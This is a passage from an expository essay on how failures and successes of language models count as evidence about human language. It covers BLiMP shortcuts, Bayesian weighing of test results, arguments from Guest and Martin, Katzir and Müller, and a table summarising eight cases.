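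In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald agree that similar behaviour does not prove similar mechanisms, but they would gladly study the aliens. If sharks with easily examined brains arrived among dolphin scientists, the dolphins could learn which features of their own way of hunting were essential. They also expect more convergence than Resnik does. Resnik thinks language, unlike object recognition, divides into very distinct subproblems, while Futrell and Mahowald cite evidence that people process sound, grammar and meaning together.

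The dolphin analogy is a good argument for studying language models, but it does not meet Resnik's demand for correspondence. Scientists could form hypotheses about how dolphins hunt by studying sharks, but they would still have to test those hypotheses on dolphins. Resnik accepts language models as tools, including as sources of probabilities for theories of reading. Most of the garden-path studies needed them only for that, which does not require assuming that GPT-2 reads as people do.

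Researchers can also investigate whether models and people process these sentences through similar mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal states sometimes reflect a reanalysis of a garden-path sentence, even though surprisal greatly underestimates how much the sentence slows people down. If those internal changes were largest in the sentences that people reread most, that would be some evidence for the convergence that Futrell and Mahowald expect.

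## When a failure counts, and against what

Language models' failures to match people support very different conclusions. GPT-2's surprisal predicted much smaller delays on garden-path sentences than readers show, and researchers learned something about readers from the difference. In the *PNAS* study, text-davinci-003 answered "yes" to nearly every sentence, but its probabilities favoured the grammatical sentence in almost every pair, so its score was weaker evidence about its grammar than it appeared. Most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested preferred the wrong ending for parasitic gaps, and nobody yet knows how much of that failure is due to the models and how much to their training text.

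Learning about people from a model takes two inferences. A researcher first infers from a test score what the model has learned, and then infers something about people from the model. Some of the dispute over whether successes or failures are better evidence arises because the two sides have different inferences in mind.

### Taking away an advantage

Warstadt and Bowman argue that when a model stands in for a child, its successes are better evidence about the child than its failures are. They call anything that might help a learner an "advantage", whether it is an innate bias or something in the surroundings. To test whether learners need a particular advantage, a researcher removes it and checks whether the model still learns.

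Warstadt and Bowman give the example "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", where the last verb is embedded three clauses deep. To test whether a learner has to hear sentences like this to know that "live" would be wrong, a researcher deletes them all from a model's training text and then tests the model on the verb. If the model gets it right, and has no other advantage that children lack, then children should not need those sentences either. Children can also see what people are talking about, but Warstadt and Bowman assume that this can only make learning easier. If the model gets the verb wrong, the deleted sentences may have been necessary, or a learner who can see and hear might have managed without them. To rule out the second possibility, the researcher would have to give the model every advantage a child has.

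In principle, the reasoning also works in reverse. If a model had every human advantage and more, and still failed, people would probably fail too. Warstadt and Bowman favour successes because, in practice, researchers can remove text from training data far more easily than they can give a model a child's experience. Current models usually have some advantages over children and some disadvantages. GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical ending for parasitic gaps even though it was trained on far more text than any child reads. But its training included no sound or images, so its failure is not clear evidence that children would fail too.

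A model's success is also limited as evidence about children. Even if a model learns a pattern without a certain bias, children may still have that bias, since being born with useful knowledge gives them a head start. The researcher also has to know that the model lacked the bias. Kodner and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this about neural networks, whose built-in preferences are poorly understood.

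### Passing without the grammar

All of this assumes that a model with a good score has learned what the test is meant to measure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, reply to Warstadt and Bowman that if a model can pass a test in a way its designers did not foresee, its success is "inconclusive at best". Kodner and colleagues raise the same worry, because neural networks are notorious for exploiting accidental regularities in tests.

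A model can pass the subject-verb agreement tests in BLiMP, the standard collection of English minimal pairs, without learning that verbs agree with their subjects. Six of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs test this agreement. In four of them, the subject and verb are side by side, as in "The dogs bark", so a program that only tracked pairs of neighbouring words could pass. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could get every item right by making the verb agree with the first noun, a rule that fails on sentences like "Near the lake the dogs bark".

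An average over the six sets can therefore mislead. Suppose a model scores 95% on the four easy sets and guesses on the other two:

(4 × 95% + 2 × 50%) / 6 = 80%

That looks like a respectable grasp of agreement, but the model cannot connect a subject to a verb across a single noun.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each set in BLiMP, based only on word order or the presence of a particular word. The rules averaged 84.35%, higher than the 75–80% that six base models reached when scored by average log probability in the probing study by Wang, Qiu and colleagues. In a similar collection with a child's vocabulary, one contrast about islands could be solved just by choosing the sentence whose third-last word was "the".

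The rules are not a fair comparison for a language model, because people wrote them while looking at the test. They prove that many of the pairs can be solved without grammar, but not that models solve them that way. A program that learns from text is a better comparison. One such program, which predicts each word from the four before it, did almost as well as neural models on the four agreement sets where subject and verb are adjacent. It fell far below chance on the two sets with an intervening noun. The neural models also did worse on those two, but by at most 20.5 percentage points. Only those two sets are evidence that the neural models had learned to match a verb to an earlier noun across an intervening one, and even that might be only the first-noun rule.

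The researchers also used 2,391 pairs built from sentences in a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, which are more varied than BLiMP's. A program that used only the two preceding words did about as well as BabyBERTa, a small neural model designed to learn from speech to children. They point out that if good scores were enough, this program would be as good a model of acquisition as BabyBERTa. The comparison was uneven, though, because the program had learned from 100 million words and one version of BabyBERTa from only about 5 million.

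Each kind of sentence in that material came in eight versions with different words. People's ratings varied little between versions, with an average standard deviation of 0.288. The neural models' averages were between 0.451 and 0.554, so their judgements depended more on the particular words. The program that looks two words back was again the closest to people on this measure, at 0.331. A system that nobody would take for a speaker can therefore match people on one measure.

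Even a sound test can make a model seem more humanlike than it is if researchers run it only at the end of training. Kirov and Cotterell's network learned to add "-ed" after training on more than 3,000 verbs, but Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that children learn the rule by about the age of three, when they know around 300 verbs.

### What one failure is worth

The value of a failure depends on how likely the model was to fail anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has learned agreement and that it has not, and that a model without this knowledge would fail a certain test with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the knowledge is absent, once the model has failed:

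P(absent | failure) = P(failure | absent) · P(absent) / P(failure)

P(failure) counts both ways of failing, with the knowledge and without it. If the test is so awkward that even a knowledgeable model would fail with probability 0.6, then

P(absent | failure) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The failure has moved the researcher only from 0.5 to 0.6. If a knowledgeable model would fail with probability 0.1, the answer is very different:

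P(absent | failure) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

The same calculation works for successes. The next table adds a test that most models pass whether or not they have the knowledge, because they can use a shortcut. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of failing without the knowledge | Chance of failing with it | Probability of absence after a failure | Probability of presence after a success |
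|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Fair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Has a shortcut | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Whether successes or failures tell us more about what a model knows depends on the test. If the test is awkward, a model can fail it despite knowing the grammar, so a success is better evidence than a failure. Asking text-davinci-003 whether a sentence was grammatical was probably a test of this kind. If the test has a shortcut, a model can pass without knowing the grammar, so passing is almost no evidence of knowledge, but failing is good evidence that the model lacks it. BLiMP's items with adjacent subjects and verbs are an example.

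A defender who chooses the figure of 0.6 only after the model has failed can excuse any failure. Researchers can estimate the figure independently by giving the test to models that have already shown the knowledge in some other way. They also need to check whether failures are independent before combining them. Failures on two unrelated awkward tests would raise the probability of absence to 0.69, but if the tests share a confusing instruction, that instruction may have caused both failures. Similarly, eight hundred answers to one wording of a question provide far less evidence than eight hundred independent tests would.

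### Two clocks and four networks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how neuroscientists reason from networks to brains. A common argument in that field runs: if a model's behaviour correlates with human data, the model does what people do; this model's behaviour correlates with human data; so it does what people do. Guest and Martin think the conditional is the wrong way round. What researchers can reasonably believe is this:

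If a model does what people do, then its behaviour will correlate with human data.

Arguing backwards from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a street may also be wet because someone has washed it. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but nobody could learn how the clockwork runs by opening the electronic one.

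Arguing from a mismatch, by contrast, is valid. If a model's behaviour does not correlate with human data, the model does not do what people do. This argument seems to favour failures as evidence, whereas Warstadt and Bowman favour successes, because the two pairs of researchers are assessing different claims. One success is enough to show that something can be learned. The claim that a model does what people do requires agreement in every case tested, so one clear disagreement refutes it.

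What the disagreement defeats is fairly narrow, however. The conditional is about one model, and in practice it needs a further assumption about the test:

If this model does what people do, and the test measures the same thing in both, then the results will match.

A mismatch shows only that one of the two conditions is false. Even if the model is at fault, other models may not be. Guest and Martin describe how vision researchers react when an alteration invisible to people makes a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The researchers conclude that the network does not resemble human vision in this respect and needs different training or design, but they do not abandon neural networks as models of vision. Guest and Martin find this reasonable, but inconsistent with treating a good correlation as proof that a network sees as people do.

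Networks differ enough that one network's failure may say little about another. Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni in which the entire training set was four strings of letters with their answers:

- aabaa → b
- bbabb → a
- aaaaa → a
- bbbbb → b

The answer could be the middle letter or the third letter. The string "aaabaaa" separates the two rules, since its middle letter is b and its third is a. Four widely used kinds of network were given exactly the same evidence. Transformers and one kind of recurrent network strongly preferred the middle letter, while another kind of recurrent network and a convolutional network strongly preferred the third.

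Whether a model fails can also depend on its training task. Futrell and Mahowald describe recurrent networks that were trained to turn statements into questions and learned a rule based on word order, the mistake linguists had predicted. Ahuja and colleagues later trained models on the same data with a different, more realistic task, and those models learned the rule based on sentence structure. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the earlier result that neural networks cannot learn the structural rule from those data.

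But defenders cannot keep changing the network after every failure and still take credit for every success. Baroni counted 13 relevant papers at a 2018 workshop on analysing language networks, 12 of which studied recurrent networks. Two years later, all nine relevant papers studied Transformers. None gave a linguistic reason for the choice, and researchers had switched largely because Transformers worked better in applications. If nobody commits to a design, no failure can count against a theory. Baroni would treat the untrained design as a general theory of possible grammars and the trained network as a grammar of one language. A wrong judgement would then count against that grammar, but only failures across languages and repeated training runs would count seriously against the design.

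### Human-centred bias

Researchers are used to the idea that a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers too rarely consider that a model can also fail a test despite having the ability, and they identify two biases that favour people.

They call one of them auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing, when something else may have caused the failure. The task may add a demand, such as answering a question about grammaticality, or the model may have too little computation before it answers, as in the sentence about glow sticks and jars. Another mechanism may also interfere, as when a bilingual child fails to produce a word in one language because the other language's word comes to mind first.

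Something similar happens in small networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can develop a general method for adding but still get new sums wrong because answers it memorised earlier interfere. Its scores on new sums improve once training removes those memorised answers. Before then, someone who saw only the wrong answers would conclude that the network had no general method, and could find the method only by looking inside the network. Excusing GPT-2's errors on nested clauses in this way would require finding both the mechanism that gets agreement right and the one that overrides it.

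It is often hard to tell an obstacle to using an ability from a part of the ability itself. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. Whether the failures count against the models' ability to reason by analogy depends on whether finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is a separate skill or part of seeing the analogy, which test scores can't settle.

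The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that adds by a general but unfamiliar method can still add, whereas a list of memorised sums doesn't cover new ones. They are right if the question is whether the model has the ability. But the difference matters to a linguist who wants to know how people do it, as with the two clocks. If someone offers a language model as a theory of the human mechanism, a different mechanism is itself a failure, even if every answer is correct.

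### Failures as a matter of principle

Some linguists think that no better test or newer model would help. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argued in 2024 that all the best theories of human language separate competence from performance and correctness from likelihood. These theories also account for constituents, for what follows logically from what, and for the division of language into components. Fox and Katzir argued that a language model, considered as a theory, explains none of this, and concluded that it "cannot be considered a scientific theory at all" (quoted in Müller 2025, *Large Language Models*).

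The most precise argument of this kind comes from a lecture that Katzir (2026) gave, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*. A good scientist, in this account, looks for the hypothesis that makes the following sum as small as possible:

|H| + |D : H|

|H| is the length of the hypothesis, and |D : H| is the length of a description of the data that makes use of it. Training a language model reduces only |D : H|, which for such a model is the total surprisal of the text. Katzir's illustration is a puzzle with strings such as "abbcdd", "aabbccdd" and "aaaabccccd". The rule is that there are as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's. ChatGPT did not find it, and Katzir says that this failure "is not an accident".

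As an invented example, suppose there are eight such strings. A learner could memorise them, using 200 bits for the list and 3 bits to pick out each string. Or it could state the rule in 40 bits and use 6 bits per string to specify how many a's and b's it has.

| Hypothesis | \|H\| | \|D : H\| | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memorised list | 200 bits | 24 bits | 224 bits |
| The rule | 40 bits | 48 bits | 88 bits |

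A learner that considers only |D : H| prefers the list, and one that considers the sum prefers the rule.

This objection does not depend on how many sentences a model gets wrong, so greater accuracy would not resolve it. But it applies to the training target, not to neural networks as such. In work cited in the same lecture, Katzir and his colleagues trained networks to minimise both terms and got better results. A learner can also still prefer simple hypotheses when |H| is left out of the target. Futrell and Mahowald point out that in large networks, soft preferences determine what is learned more than any hard limit on what the network can represent. Experiments such as the ones on impossible languages can test whether these preferences favour the rules that linguists consider simple.

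Müller objects that Fox and Katzir's standard would also disqualify theories that linguists already have. It would rule out usage-based construction grammar, which explains grammar as patterns learned through use, because that theory rejects the distinction between competence and performance. It would also rule out grammars that describe links between words and do without constituents. Chomskyan grammars would fail too, because in Müller's view their architecture is incompatible with what psychologists know about how people process sentences. Müller thinks usage-based construction grammar and Chomskyan grammar are both bad theories, but still theories, because leaving out an important property of language makes a theory wrong without disqualifying it as a theory.

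This reply corrects Fox and Katzir's wording more than it helps the models, since it still treats them as wrong theories, which is not what Piantadosi hoped for. Müller does not accept that the models are theories at all. If engineers built a perfect replica of somebody's brain, it would judge every sentence as that person does, but linguists would still have to explain how both brains work. On that view, a language model's errors and successes can neither refute nor confirm it as a theory of language. It can still be a useful experimental subject because it never gets tired, provided that researchers check the results on people.

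Futrell and Mahowald think that many objections of principle share a mistake, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. Futrell and Mahowald set it out in four steps, which in short are:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that statistics about strings cannot capture such a system.
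4. Therefore, language models do not capture it.

The conclusion does not follow, because step 3 applies only to the simple models Chomsky had in mind. Step 2 describes what a language model learns from, but a learner can represent more than its input contains. Children, for example, learn from a stream of sound, but nobody infers that they can represent only sound. Probabilistic grammars already combine probability with structure.

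Futrell and Mahowald's main example of the strawman is the commentary by Bolhuis and colleagues, who contrast the "probabilistic nature" of the models with the recursive operations of the mind. The label fits their argument well, but it fits Katzir's argument about |H| less well because Katzir accepts that a network could learn the right rule with a different training target. Refuting the strawman shows only that a language model could represent grammatical structure. To find out whether a particular model does, researchers still need tests that it can't pass by using shortcuts, or experiments that change its internal states.

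### From how-possibly to how-actually

Suzuki and Sugawara think that those who dismiss language models and those who want them to replace linguistic theory both wrongly treat explanation as all or nothing. They propose a scale that runs from how-possibly explanations, like Schelling's model of segregation, to how-actually explanations, which identify the real mechanism.

A model used only to show how something could possibly happen does not need to work like a person, but it must be credible given what specialists know. A model that learned from trillions of words is therefore a poor counterexample to a claim about children.

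The how-actually end is much more demanding. Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements that the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. First, the model must take the same kind of input as people, do the relevant task and predict human behaviour broadly, including errors. Second, its internal states must map onto the brain by the same sort of transformation that relates one person's brain to another's. Their example of success is an object-recognition network whose layers match stages of the visual pathway and which confuses roughly the same objects that people and monkeys do.

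Language models fall short of matching human behaviour because they underestimate how much garden-path sentences slow readers down, and most learn from far more text than a child hears. The evidence from brains is disputed. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that Transformers predicted much of the brain's response to sentences, and that even untrained ones predicted some of it. Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the data in 2024 and attributed much of this success to simple properties such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also disagree about where the brain's language areas begin and end, so it is unclear what a correct mapping would look like.

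How much a failure matters therefore depends on where someone has placed the model on the scale from how-possibly to how-actually explanations. The garden-path results are a serious problem for a how-actually explanation of reading, but they are irrelevant to whether a network can learn agreement from text. The failures on parasitic gaps weaken a how-possibly explanation, because a model that has not learned a pattern is not proof that the pattern can be learned.

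A single scale hides whether a network is humanlike in what it learns from or in how it works. A network could learn from exactly what a child hears and still work nothing like a brain, while another trained on far more text might resemble the brain more closely. Suzuki and Sugawara describe research on both kinds of network as moving towards how-actually explanation, but the first network would be better evidence about learning and the second about processing.

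### The eight cases

Better-matched tests or newer models removed much of the failure in the judgements of single sentences, the nested clauses and the chatbot puzzles. The failures involving garden-path delays and the amount of text that models need have been more persistent. With impossible languages, the alleged failure is that the models learn too much, and the results depend on the language and the model. For each failure, the table lists the claim it counts against and, in the last column, one it does not. This does not prove the claims in the last column, and some of them rest on evidence that has its own problems.

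| Case | Claim the failure counts against | Claim it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a sentence is grammatical | The models of 2022 and early 2023 judge sentences as speakers do | The same models had learned many of the contrasts that the sentences tested |
| Sorting sentences by probability | A cut-off in raw probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Models contain information about grammaticality |
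| Nested clauses | GPT-2 applies one agreement rule reliably at every depth | Larger models can handle nesting when they get some of the help that people had |
| Puzzles about grammar and meaning | o3-mini-high analyses sentences better than a linguist | A model can learn to use English without being able to analyse it |
| Parasitic gaps and similar patterns | The networks tested can learn these patterns from a child's share of text | Networks can learn simple filler-gap dependencies from text |
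| Impossible languages | Language models share a sharp human boundary between possible and impossible languages | GPT-2 learns English more easily than most shuffled versions of it |
| Children's errors and the course of learning | Networks learn in the same order as children, and from as little | A network can learn the English past tense without an explicit rule |
| Garden-path sentences | Surprisal from ordinary language models explains the whole delay | Predictability explains much of the delay when readers move on without looking back |
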